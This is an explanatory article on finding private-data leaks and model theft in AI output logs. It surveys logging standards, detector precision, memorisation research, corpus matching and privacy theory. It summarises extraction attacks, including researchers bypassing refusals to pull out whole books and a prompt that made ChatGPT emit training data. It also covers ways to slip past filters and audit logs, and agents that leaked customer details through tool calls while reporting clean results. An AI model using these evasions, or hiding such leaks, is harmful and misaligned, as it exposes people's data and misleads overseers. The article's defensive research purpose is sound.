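# Detecting data leaks and model theft from logged AI outputs

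## What an output log records and what it is meant to catch

An output log is a stored record of a language model's answers, usually with the prompts that led to them and some data about each exchange, such as the account, time, network address and amount of text. Providers and deployers both keep these logs. A provider runs the model and sells access to it through an inference API, which lets other software send prompts and receive answers. A deployer builds a product on that access, such as a bank's chat assistant. Both need the logs for billing and finding faults, and also search them for misuse.

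Output logs are meant to catch two harms in particular. An output may disclose private information to someone with no right to it, or someone may copy the model by asking it a great many questions and training another model on the answers. Both harms happen through the same interface, and security catalogues tend to group them together, but they leave very different traces in a log.

### One request, step by step

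Suppose that a customer of an insurance company asks the company's chat assistant what has happened to a claim. The insurer is the deployer, and the model runs on a provider's machines. At each stage of the exchange one of the two companies, or both, can write something down. (A token, in the table, is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, a word or part of one.)

| Stage | What a log can hold | Who can record it |
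|---|---|---|
| The customer signs in and types | Account, session, time, IP address, device identifier, the question | Deployer |
| The assistant fetches the claim file | Identifiers of the passages, their rank, the permissions behind the search | Deployer |
| The assistant sends the full prompt to the API | Prompt text, API key, the insurer's network address, input token count | Both |
| The model works on the prompt | Hidden reasoning, model version, running time, errors | Provider; the deployer sees a summary at most |
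| The model calls a tool | Tool name, arguments, result | Both |
| The model answers | Output text, output token count | Both |
| A filter checks the answer | What the filter detected, and whether it blocked or changed the text | Whoever runs the filter |
| The provider charges for the call | Billing name, payment method, total use | Provider |

Most of these fields appear in *Input threats*, a chapter of the AI Exchange, an open guide to AI security from the software-security foundation OWASP. The chapter does not list payment details. These are normally stored in a separate billing system, so an investigator has to join them to the log by account.

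The provider sees all of the insurer's customers as a single account, so it cannot tell on its own which customer received which answer. The insurer can tell, and also knows whose claim file was involved, but it sees only its own traffic. The insurer is therefore better placed to judge whether an answer went to the wrong person, while the provider is better placed to notice forty accounts asking for the same kind of thing.

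OWASP advises logging identifiers and hashes (short fingerprints computed from the text) for retrieved documents instead of the passages themselves, because a log of everything that went into the model is another place private data can leak from. An investigator can still use them to work out whether a document supplied the answer or the model made it up, and whether the search reached a file that the user had no right to see. OWASP treats hidden reasoning, the working that a model writes before its answer, as further output and warns against reading it as a faithful account of what the model computed.

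How much of this a company keeps depends on its settings. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a standard still in development for recording calls to models, represents each call as a "span", a single timed entry. It marks the token counts in that entry as "Recommended" and the chat history as "Opt-In". In OpenTelemetry's example, the history contains a user's question about the weather in Paris, the model's call to a weather service, and the service's reply. A company that never opts in would know, for example, that a 100-token prompt produced a 180-token answer, but not what either contained. It might still detect a surge in use from such a log, but could not find a leaked password.

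### Logging, monitoring, filtering and investigation

People in this field use several words loosely for four different activities. Logging means keeping the record. Monitoring means examining it, by program or by eye, while the traffic is running or afterwards. Filtering means checking an output before delivery and blocking or masking it if necessary. Investigation means going back to the record once somebody suspects that harm has occurred.

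Of the four, only filtering can stop a particular output from reaching its reader, and only if the check finishes before the text is sent. Many services stream an answer in fragments as the model writes it, and OWASP describes how this can defeat a careless filter. If the filter checks each fragment alone, it misses a password split across two of them. If it joins each fragment to the previous one, it finds the password, and may even log a successful detection, but only after the first part has been sent. The service can prevent this by holding back any text that could still turn out to be part of a match, though this slows delivery somewhat.

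Monitoring after delivery may allow someone to prevent harm that hasn't happened yet, so late detection is more useful against copying than against disclosure. An answer containing a stranger's medical details does its harm as soon as it is delivered, although the owner of a leaked password can still change it before anyone uses it. If a copying campaign needs a million answers and has collected two hundred thousand, the provider can withhold the rest by closing the accounts. OWASP similarly says, in general terms, that automatic blocking can reduce an attack's impact to zero if the detector is confident enough, while slower responses such as throttling or suspension help most when an attack unfolds over time.

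Investigators need to find out who received an output, through which account and from which document, so that the company knows whom it must notify. A copy of the answer alone proves little, because the same prompt can produce different answers on different occasions. OWASP recommends a signed entry that links the input, the model version and settings, and the output, with an independent time stamp, so that nobody can alter or backdate the entry unnoticed.

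### What security guidance asks of a log

The American research non-profit MITRE maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and countermeasures against them. It lists data leaks and model theft under one technique, AML.T0024, "Exfiltration via AI Inference API", which has three variants: inferring whether a given item was in the training data, reconstructing training data from the model's confidence scores, and extracting a working copy of the model. MITRE grades the first two as "Feasible" and the third as "Realized".

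In its countermeasure on logging, AML.M0024 "AI Telemetry Logging", MITRE tells operators to log the inputs and outputs of deployed models and, where a model acts as an agent, its intermediate steps, data access and tool use. MITRE adds that logging may deter attackers who want to stay unnoticed. It describes what logging achieves against the technique in a single sentence, repeated unchanged for all three variants: "Telemetry logging can help identify if sensitive data has been exfiltrated". This fits the third variant badly, because the answers someone collects to copy a model need not be sensitive. MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, D3FEND, does not yet fill the gap. Its page *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* repeats the definition and does not link the technique to any artifacts, the digital objects in which a defender might look for it.

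OWASP's "monitor use" control covers both live interception and later analysis. OWASP asks operators to record who used the model, when, with what input and what result, to correlate those records across users and sessions, and to decide in advance how to respond to each kind of alert. It says that protection against copying is typically hard where a service allows intensive use. Detection depends on spotting heavy use over a wide range of inputs, and every such alert needs further analysis because the use may be benign.

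The most official of these documents is *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the NSA wrote with six other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend logging inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, with automatic alerts. They tell operators to watch for attempts to extract data from the model or aggregate its responses, and for very frequent or repetitive inputs. They also recommend encrypted logs and unalterable backups. The advice is for organisations that run somebody else's model on their own premises or in a private cloud. It expressly excludes those that only use a system others deploy, so the insurer in the example, which rents its model through an API, could apply the advice only by analogy.

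A table of security controls from RAND, the American policy research organisation, comes closer to separating the two harms. For models inside a company's internal products, RAND lists auditing interactions with the model and checking its outputs as defences against sensitive disclosure, but not against model stealing. The controls it lists against model stealing include monitoring for unauthorised access and misuse.

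MITRE, OWASP, and the NSA and its partners give no detection rates with their advice on logging. MITRE says only that it "can help". OWASP says the benefit depends on how accurate and timely the detection is. To test detectors of unusual input, it suggests running them on normal use and setting the threshold where the share of false alarms is still acceptable. The guidance shows what practitioners consider worth keeping, but data would be needed to establish how often anyone finds harm in those logs.

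### One output or many

A disclosure is an output that gives information to someone not entitled to it, so whether an output is a disclosure depends on the recipient as well as the text. For example, a claimant should be told the status of their claim, but giving the same answer to their neighbour is a disclosure. Model extraction is the use of a model's outputs to copy its behaviour or to recover its parameters, the numbers set during training. Whether someone's use of the outputs counts as extraction depends on their purpose, which is rarely clear from a single answer.

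A checker can detect a leaked password from a single output if it knows what is secret. For example, an assistant at a software firm, asked how to connect to a test database, might reply with working instructions that include another team's live password. That one log record contains the whole leak, and a checker with a list of the firm's passwords will find it by simple comparison. Detection is harder without the list, because models often make up plausible passwords in sample code and nothing in the string itself distinguishes a real password from an invented one.

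A request for a function that sorts a list of dates might come from a student, a working programmer, or a script collecting a million such answers to train a rival model. The log record would look the same in each case, and even an expert could not tell them apart by reading it. The answer becomes part of a theft only later, when someone uses it to train the rival model on their own computers. Any evidence in the log would lie in how this request relates to others, including how many there are, how much of a subject they cover, and which accounts sent them. OWASP makes the same point about probing attacks in general, which can appear benign when each input is read alone and become detectable only when someone analyses the series.

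Anthropic describes an alleged example of the second case in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), where it accuses three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach through legitimate use. Distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), is also a normal technique that laboratories use to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. A provider therefore has to establish both that the requests belong together and that whoever sent them had no permission to use the answers in this way.

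Detectors typically look for disclosure in a single output and for extraction in a traffic window, which is a batch of requests, from one account or several, judged as a whole. This division is not strict. A user can draw out a secret in pieces over several turns, or ask for it in an encoding such as base64 that a pattern-matching filter does not recognise. OWASP estimates that testing whether a person's record was in the training data may take one query or many.

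### Four measures of a detector

Whatever the unit, the same four numbers describe how well a detector works. Suppose that a log holds 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are disclosures, and that a detector produces this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosures | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Innocent outputs | 20 | 970 | 990 |
| Total | 28 | 972 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are real (in this log, 10 of 1,000, or 1%). The true-positive rate is the share of real cases that the detector flags (8 of 10, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags (20 of 990, or about 2%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real (8 of 28, or about 29%), so a reviewer who opens every flag will find nothing wrong in about seven out of ten.

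The true-positive and false-positive rates belong to the detector and the kind of material it sees. Precision depends on the base rate *b* as well:

precision = (true-positive rate × *b*) ÷ (true-positive rate × *b* + false-positive rate × (1 − *b*))

If only 1 output in 1,000 is a disclosure and the detector performs the same, precision falls from 29% to about 4%, or one real case in every 26 flags. In a large service, where the base rate may be far lower, this effect outweighs everything else. The same calculation applies to extraction, with windows in place of outputs, but a false positive then puts a whole customer under suspicion.

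An operator cannot calculate all four numbers from its own log. It can calculate the precision by checking the flagged outputs, but the true-positive rate and the base rate also depend on the two missed disclosures in the table, which are among 972 outputs that nobody has read. To measure those rates, someone has to read a random sample of the unflagged outputs, which finds few cases when cases are rare, or run the detector on material in which the real cases are already known.

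## Training data that reappears in outputs

When a leaked secret comes from a model's training data, anyone who holds the training corpus, the text from which the model learned, can compare each logged output with it and look for copied passages. Researchers have made this comparison work on trillions of tokens, but it also flags harmless matches and misses some copied passages.

### What counts as memorisation

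Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce particular passages of its training data, which is narrower than the ability to recall facts. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which completed a made-up San Francisco address with the correct postcode, 94107. GPT-2 learned this from its training data, but it could have done so from any number of pages. Carlini and colleagues therefore call a string "k-eidetic memorised" if the model can produce it and it appears in at most *k* training documents. By this measure, a phone number from one web page is a much stronger case of memorisation than the spelling of a common word.

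A model may also invent data that looks private. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, searched 15,000 ChatGPT outputs for apparent personal details and looked these up in a large collection of web text. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details, 85.8% contained real ones. In the rest, the model had invented the details or the collection lacked them. These outputs came from a deliberate attack, so the share in ordinary traffic could be quite different.

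To test for memorisation, a tester usually gives the model the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data, makes it choose the most likely next token each time (greedy decoding), and checks whether the following 50 tokens match the original exactly. Nasr and colleagues call a passage that passes this test "discoverably" memorised. They call a passage "extractable" if someone can draw it out without access to the training data. The two categories overlap only partly. In a sample from the corpus of GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, 5,010 passages were discoverable. Several hundred billion tokens of generated text contained 1,799 of these, along with 618 passages that the first test had missed.

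Both definitions require an exact copy, but near-verbatim definitions allow a few changes, such as up to five token insertions, deletions or substitutions. When such changes were allowed, the share of Wikipedia passages that counted as extractable from the open model OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.42% to 2.57%, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026).

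Greedy decoding is also unrealistic, because most services choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage that fails the greedy test because its 37th token was only the model's second choice. With random sampling, the model produced the whole passage in 16.2% of attempts. Hayes and colleagues therefore define memorisation by two numbers, calling a passage (*n*, *p*)-discoverably extractable if *n* attempts produce it at least once with probability *p* or more.

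A model may give a passage a high probability only because the passage is easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a passage as memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than similar text the model cannot have seen. To count as extractable, the passage must also be likely to appear within a realistic number of attempts. For the open model Llama 3.1 70B, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* met the first condition, but only 12.3% would appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the rest would take longer than the age of the universe to appear, at a thousand attempts a second. Such passages will never turn up in an output log, so a log can show only part of what a model has memorised.

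### From one attempt to a large service

Suppose that a certain prompt leads a model to produce a memorised passage with probability 0.001. The chance that one attempt does not produce it is 0.999, and the chance that 1,000 independent attempts all fail to produce it is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times. The chance of at least one appearance is therefore:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

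If a prompt has a 0.1% chance of reproducing a training passage on each attempt, the chance of seeing the passage at least once is about 10% after 100 attempts and 95% after 3,000. A tester who tries the prompt once, or even 100 times, will probably conclude that the passage is safe.

The attempts can come from many people, none of whom is trying to extract the passage. If a service answers a billion requests a day and one in a million happens to lead towards this passage, that makes 1,000 attempts a day and a 63% chance that somebody receives the passage that day. Over a week, the chance exceeds 99.9%. A model also memorises many passages, each with its own probability of appearing, so the chance that at least one of them appears is higher still. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

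Models can repeat text from the web even when answering ordinary requests. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google for writing such as tutorials, travel posts and short stories, and compared the answers with 10 terabytes of public web text. Depending on the model, 7% to 15% of the generated text was in passages of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. They found similar rates in about 73,000 logged conversations between real users and older models.

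Fifty characters is less than a line of print, and many of these runs were stock phrases. People also repeat stock phrases, but less often, and the typical text in the human writing that Aerni and colleagues used for comparison contained no such run. When asked for news articles, the models copied almost twice as much about events that predated the end of their training data as about later ones, which suggests that memorisation accounts for a good part of the overlap. About 2.5% of answers contained a matching run of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. At that last rate, a service that gave a million such answers a day would produce about a hundred 1,000-character copies daily. Most of them would not disclose anything, because the comparison text was all public.

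### What researchers have extracted

Data extraction means querying a model deliberately to make it reproduce training data. Carlini and colleagues showed that this works on GPT-2, although many people before 2020 had assumed that large models would leak very little because they see most of their data only a few times during training. They generated a large amount of text, used several scores to pick out 1,800 passages that looked memorised, and searched for them on the web. GPT-2's creators then helped them check the passages against the training data, and more than 600 were exact copies. One contained a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

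Nasr and colleagues did the same on a much larger scale with ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo). With ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of its output tokens belonged to a 50-token sequence found in their web collection, so it seemed almost free of memorised text. They then found a type of prompt that made the model abandon its chat style and emit training data about 150 times as often. For $200 in API fees, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They estimated that a bigger budget could yield hundreds of millions of 50-token sequences, about a gigabyte of text.

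OpenAI's training data was secret, so Nasr and colleagues confirmed that the passages were training data by matching them against nine terabytes of text from four public training collections. To see how much this missed, they searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150, while the automatic check had found only 70. The attack did not work on the other production models they tried. They reported the weakness to OpenAI 90 days before publishing.

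More recent work has recovered whole books. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models then in service (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model a short opening passage and repeatedly asked it to continue. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers had to bypass their safeguards. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

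| Model | Share of book recovered | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests | Safeguards bypassed first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 480 | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 171 | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 52 | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 31 | $1.37 | Yes |

Each row shows the best single run, and the settings differed for each model, so the table can't be used to rank the models by safety. Most of the other attempts recovered a tenth of the book or less. Ahmed and colleagues counted only passages with at least 100 matching words. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, too late for any of the models to have learned it, and none of them could continue it. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application by the end of November 2025, but the procedure still worked on some of the systems in December.

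A book recovered in this way would be spread across dozens or hundreds of logged answers. A check on one answer might find a page of copied text, but an investigator would have to combine the answers from the whole session to see how much of the book had leaked.

### Comparing a log with the corpus

No program can read through trillions of tokens for every output, so the first step is to build an index of the corpus. Nasr and colleagues used a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that begins there. If the whole corpus were "to be or not to be", the list would be:

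1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
5. to be
6. to be or not to be

Suppose an output contains "to be sure". The program finds where this would fit in the list, after the sixth entry, and compares it with its neighbour. They share "to be", so that is the longest match starting at "to". The program then repeats the search from the next word of the output. Because the list is sorted, each comparison halves the part still to be searched, so about 40 comparisons are enough for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

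The operator must also decide how long a match has to be before it counts. Nasr and colleagues compared the training collections with news articles written later and found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations, so they set the minimum at 50 to be safe. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* shows that a shorter minimum produces false matches. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage from its training data, OLMo 2 32B produced the next 10 tokens exactly in 7.54% of cases. For passages from articles dated after its training ended, the rate was about 1.84%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent copying was just good prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

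Before counting matches, the checker needs to exclude any text that the model could have copied from its prompt. A user who pastes in an article and asks for corrections will get most of it back, whether or not the model was trained on it. Aerni and colleagues deducted such overlaps from their counts. An operator can do this only if it has logged the prompt, including any documents the system fetched to answer it.

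The checker can find copies with small changes by joining matches that are close together. Ahmed and colleagues first joined runs separated by no more than two words and discarded any result under 20 words. They then joined the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and kept only passages with at least 100 matching words. This method would recognise a page of a novel in which the model had altered a word in every other sentence.

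A search by meaning can find more reused training data. The checker uses a second model to turn each training passage and each output into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts have similar lists, and then finds the training passage nearest to each output. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) applied this method to post-training data, the examples that teach a model how to respond to users, and found that many outputs were exact or very close copies. But the method always returns a nearest passage, so someone has to decide how similar it must be to count as a match.

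Canaries avoid most of these difficulties. A canary is a unique made-up string planted in the data before training, such as a false customer record with a reference of 20 random letters. There are about 2 × 10^28 such references, so the model has practically no chance of guessing the right one. If the canary appears in an output and was not in the prompt, the model has leaked it. The search needs only the list of canaries, so the owner of a dataset can check outputs for leaks without seeing the rest of the corpus. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) note in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that some formal definitions of leakage also use canaries, comparing how likely a model is to produce a canary with and without it in the training set.

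A canary's absence from the outputs is weaker evidence than its presence, because the real records may be easier to extract. For instance, they may occur several times in the corpus while the canary occurs once. A canary also can't be added to a model that has already finished training.

### What it takes to run OLMoTrace

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the full training data of its OLMo models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) used this data to build *OLMoTrace*, a public tool that traces the models' answers to their training text within seconds. Its index covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

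OLMoTrace uses a suffix array, as described above, to find the longest runs in an answer that occur word for word in the corpus. It keeps the runs with the rarest tokens, up to one for every 20 tokens in the answer, so that common phrases do not crowd out distinctive ones. It then fetches up to ten documents containing each run, merges any overlaps, and ranks the documents by how closely they relate to the conversation. In one example, OLMo stated that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool showed the user web pages with those words.

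The service runs on a machine with 64 virtual processors, 256 gigabytes of memory, 40 terabytes of solid-state disk and no graphics processors. The institute keeps a second machine for reliability. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, tracing took 4.46 seconds per answer. Most of that time was spent reading the disk, about 960 times for each token. One machine could therefore trace about 19,000 answers a day, and a service with a million answers a day would need around 50 machines to check them all. An operator that can wait for results could trace answers more cheaply in batches. Nasr and colleagues built their index and matched all their outputs in three weeks on one large machine.

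Liu and colleagues designed OLMoTrace to help people explore a model, and it would need changes before it could search for leaks. It ends every match at a full stop or line break, so it would divide a copied paragraph into sentences. Liu and colleagues also warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output, because the model may have learned the words elsewhere.

Detecting copied training data also depends on which part of an answer the log contains. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on OLMo's answers to moral questions and found little copying overall. Of the tokens that matched training data, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its final decision. If other models behave similarly, a deployer whose provider withholds the reasoning would miss most of the matches.

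### Four difficult outputs

Suppose a user asks for Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and the model recites it. Nasr and colleagues recovered the entire poem from ChatGPT. A corpus check will correctly find a long, exact match, but the poem is famous and out of copyright, and the user was entitled to read it. Counting the documents that contain a passage helps, since text on thousands of public pages is unlikely to be secret. Identifying the source is harder, because other works may quote the same text. A recent *Hunger Games* novel quotes the poem repeatedly, and Cooper and colleagues had to remove the quotations before they could treat the novel as text that Llama had never seen.

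A standard software licence gives an even longer match, and programmers often have to include one with their code. An operator would probably put common licences on a list of exceptions. The exception should cover only the licence, because the code beneath it may belong to someone who did not agree to its reuse. According to Nasr and colleagues, ChatGPT also sometimes combined two licences, and the result matches neither in full.

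A phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, so the 50-token minimum that makes matches reliable also excludes it. With a lower minimum, the check would find the number but also match many ordinary phrases. OLMoTrace's preference for rare tokens might help to separate them. Detectors for personal data instead look for the format of a phone number.

Even if the check finds the number on a public website, the output may still breach someone's privacy. Carlini and colleagues regard their GPT-2 example as a breach, although the contact details in it were never secret. The person had published them for a software project, and the model reproduced them in an unrelated context. After using the corpus to trace where a number came from, the operator still has to judge whether this recipient should have had it.

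A paraphrased medical record is the most serious of the four and the hardest to find. Suppose the corpus contains "Anna Lindqvist, aged 54, was admitted on 3 March with atrial fibrillation and discharged on warfarin", and the model tells someone that Ms Lindqvist is in her fifties and takes a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat discovered in early March. The two texts share hardly any words except the surname and the month, so a search for exact runs of words finds nothing. An embedding search might return the record, but it might equally return another patient's record with the same diagnosis. A reviewer would need access to the original record and would have to compare the facts one by one.

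### Why exact matching misses altered copies

Ippolito and colleagues built a filter, MemFree, that blocks every exact match to a stored list, and used it to show how much copied text an exact check still misses. As the model writes, MemFree makes it choose another token whenever the next one would complete a 10-token run from the list. To make this fast, they stored the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored run but occasionally blocks one that isn't stored. They left out runs that occur only once in the corpus, which models are less likely to memorise, and so fitted the filter for an 800-gigabyte corpus into 1.6 gigabytes.

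The filter made outputs considerably less similar to the training text, but the models still produced recognisable copies. When the filter blocked a token, a model would often write "&" for "and", misspell a word or change the punctuation, then continue the memorised passage. These copies can differ from the original in only one token out of ten.

Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in GitHub's commercial coding assistant, Copilot. It had an option to block suggestions that matched public code for about 150 characters, but it still reproduced a well-known function from the game *Quake* with the variable names translated into French. Some copied text also passed the filter when nobody was trying to evade it, such as part of a software licence with misspellings and changed capitals. In models without a filter, the researchers found up to twice as many memorised passages when they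 counted close copies as well as exact ones. They caution that their similarity measure probably includes some passages that a human reader would not call copies.

Searching the log for exact runs of training text misses altered copies, just as the filter does. If an operator uses both, the filter removes the exact copies that the search could have found and leaves the altered ones, so the search would find nothing however much the model was leaking.

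Later work suggests that the gap can be wider than Ippolito and colleagues measured. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk*, some passages had no chance of appearing word for word but more than an 85% chance of appearing with small changes. An older Llama model had a 14% probability of producing the exact text of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, and a 36% probability of producing either the exact text or one of two close variants. Estimating this risk by sampling could take about 100,000 attempts per passage. The paper's method gives a reliable minimum using about as much computation as 20 attempts, so a provider can now test for close copies before releasing a model.

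Altered copies of training data are still hard to trace in outputs. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Each new name breaks the match, leaving only short fragments that also appear in many other programs.

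### Checking without the corpus

Most deployers rent their models from providers that keep the training data secret, so they cannot index it. A deployer could collect public web text instead, as Nasr and colleagues did, but searching that collection revealed fewer than half of the copies that a manual web search found. With only 200 gigabytes of text, they would have found less than a fifth of the copies they found with nine terabytes. Private documents, which matter most for disclosure, would not be in a public collection of any size. A deployer can still check for data it supplied itself, such as fine-tuning data.

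Testing a model directly may also miss memorised text. Nasr and colleagues took 1,000 long passages that ChatGPT had already leaked, gave it the beginning of each, and asked for the last 50 tokens. It completed 3.5% of them exactly. A related model with less chat training, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, completed 75%. The chat training had hidden the memorised text from this test without removing it.

A possible substitute is membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), an attacker who uses it must already have the text, while data extraction produces the text. Someone checking a log meets this requirement, since each logged output is a text to test.

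A simple version of the test compares how predictable the text is to the model with how well an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Text that is very predictable to the model but compresses poorly may have been in its training data. Nasr and colleagues scored their 494 ChatGPT outputs this way and report that the score separates memorised from invented text with high precision. At the most lenient setting, just over 30% of the flagged outputs were on the web, close to the share in the whole sample (150 of 494), so the test adds information only at stricter settings. The sample came from an attack that produced a lot of memorised text. An ordinary log would contain a much smaller share of memorised text, so the precision would also be much lower.

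*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* describes a test with a known false-positive rate. The tester collects control texts that resemble the suspect text but cannot have been in the training data, then measures how likely the model is to produce each text. With 999 controls and a chosen false-positive rate of 1%, the suspect text must score higher than the tenth-highest control. The smallest false-positive rate the test can guarantee with *n* controls is 1/(*n* + 1), so a rate of one in a million would take about a million controls. The controls must also be comparable to the suspect text. For a suspected medical record, the tester would need other records of the same kind that the model's provider certainly never had.

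Few deployers could run either test, because both need the probability that the model assigned to each token, which a log of plain text does not contain. Ahmed and colleagues could not obtain these probabilities from any of the four commercial models they studied. A text that fails the test may still have been in the training data, because models do not memorise everything and one prompt does not bring out everything they have memorised. A positive result would not identify the document or its owner, and a deployer that has to notify somebody needs to know both.

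Membership inference could therefore help a deployer decide which outputs to investigate, but whoever holds the corpus has to search it for the source. Copilot's filter works this way, although it has gaps. GitHub hosts the public code the model learned from, so it can run the comparison itself, and its customers only have to switch the filter on.

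## Private data from users, prompts and connected documents

An assistant can also leak private data that the model never saw in training. When it answers, it may read the deployer's instructions, a customer's file, notes from earlier conversations and the results of its tools, and any of these can reach the wrong person. The operator can find such a leak without the training corpus, because the private text passed through its own systems moments before, but it must know who was entitled to see that text.

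### One address, four recipients

Suppose that the insurer's assistant has a policyholder's home address on file, and that the address appears in four outputs.

| Who receives the address | Is it a disclosure? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The policyholder, checking her own details | No | The address is hers |
| A claims handler who has to send a surveyor to the house | No | The handler needs it for her claim |
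| Another customer, asking about a different claim | Yes | He has no right to know where she lives |
| An outside server, in a form that the assistant fills in as an agent | It depends on the server and the purpose | A courier bringing a replacement needs the address, but a marketing firm doesn't |

The address is the same in every row, so even a perfect address detector would flag all four outputs without showing which ones to investigate.

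Many researchers analyse such cases with contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for reasoning about privacy expectations. As *Privacy Conductor* (2026) summarises the theory, every flow of information has five parameters: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the "transmission principle", the conditions under which the information may be passed on. The flow respects privacy only if all five fit the norms of the setting. The policyholder gave her address so that the insurer could handle her claim. If the claims handler looks it up to visit her socially, the flow breaches her privacy, even though only the transmission principle has changed.

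A log can often supply the first four parameters, but rarely the purpose unless the deployer ties each request to something like a claim number. A group chat has several recipients, and an answer has to be suitable for all of them, so the log would also need a list of who was present. Ruzzetti and colleagues, whose work *PrivacyFlow* cites, found that assistants acting for one user leak substantially more in group conversations.

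Cases in the second row of the table are harder to judge than those in the third, and models seem to leak more in them. *CI-Work* (2026) tested agents on 125 simulated workplace tasks, each mixing details the recipient needed with details the agent should have withheld. The agents generally leaked less to outsiders than to people within the company, and they leaked more to superiors than to subordinates. A detector that checks only data leaving the company would miss the internal leaks.

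### Where the data comes from

The system prompt is the instructions that the deployer gives the model before the user's first message. It may contain confidential business rules or, through carelessness, a working password. Because the deployer wrote this text, it can easily search the outputs for passages from it, provided it has logged which version was in use at the time and noted which parts are confidential. An exact search will miss the passages if the model translates them, for example when a user asks for the instructions in French.

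The log needs the identifier of each document passage that the system fetched and the user's permissions at that moment. If an employee loses access to a folder on Tuesday, a reviewer who checks current permissions on Friday will wrongly conclude that Monday's answer was a breach. The list of fetched documents also has to be complete. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes a fault that the security-training company found in July 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Copilot sometimes summarised a file without leaving an audit record that it had opened it, and a user could cause this by asking for a summary that didn't link to the file. Until Microsoft fixed the fault that August, a reviewer might have seen no sign that a departing employee had used Copilot to read a confidential file.

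Some assistants also keep a memory, which is a set of notes about a user that carries over between conversations. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) cites research in which personal data from such notes appeared in unrelated conversations or reached an attacker. To recognise such a leak, a reviewer would need to know which notes the system loaded into the prompt, when and from which conversation it had saved them, and who was using the account each time. If a couple share an account, a note about one partner's medical appointment may appear in an answer to the other, but the log will show a single user reading their own data.

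Models that use tools can leak private data in their requests to those tools as well as in their answers. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, asked five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models to prepare a product offer for an invented customer. A planted memo falsely stated that the request to the tool had to include the customer's age, gender, income and occupation. In 90 of the 120 sessions, the model also had instructions restricting the use of these details, but it included protected details in 40 of those 90. Under the strictest instructions, it did so in 8 of 30 sessions. The researchers captured the requests locally, so these figures count attempts to send the data. The false memo also put pressure on the models, so the rate in ordinary use may be much lower.

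Dong and colleagues note that when an assistant leaks private data through a tool call, its final answer may show no sign of the leak. For example, the assistant can report that an offer is ready when the request it sent to the tool included the customer's income. The log must therefore record the arguments and destination of every tool call, along with the rule on what that destination may receive.

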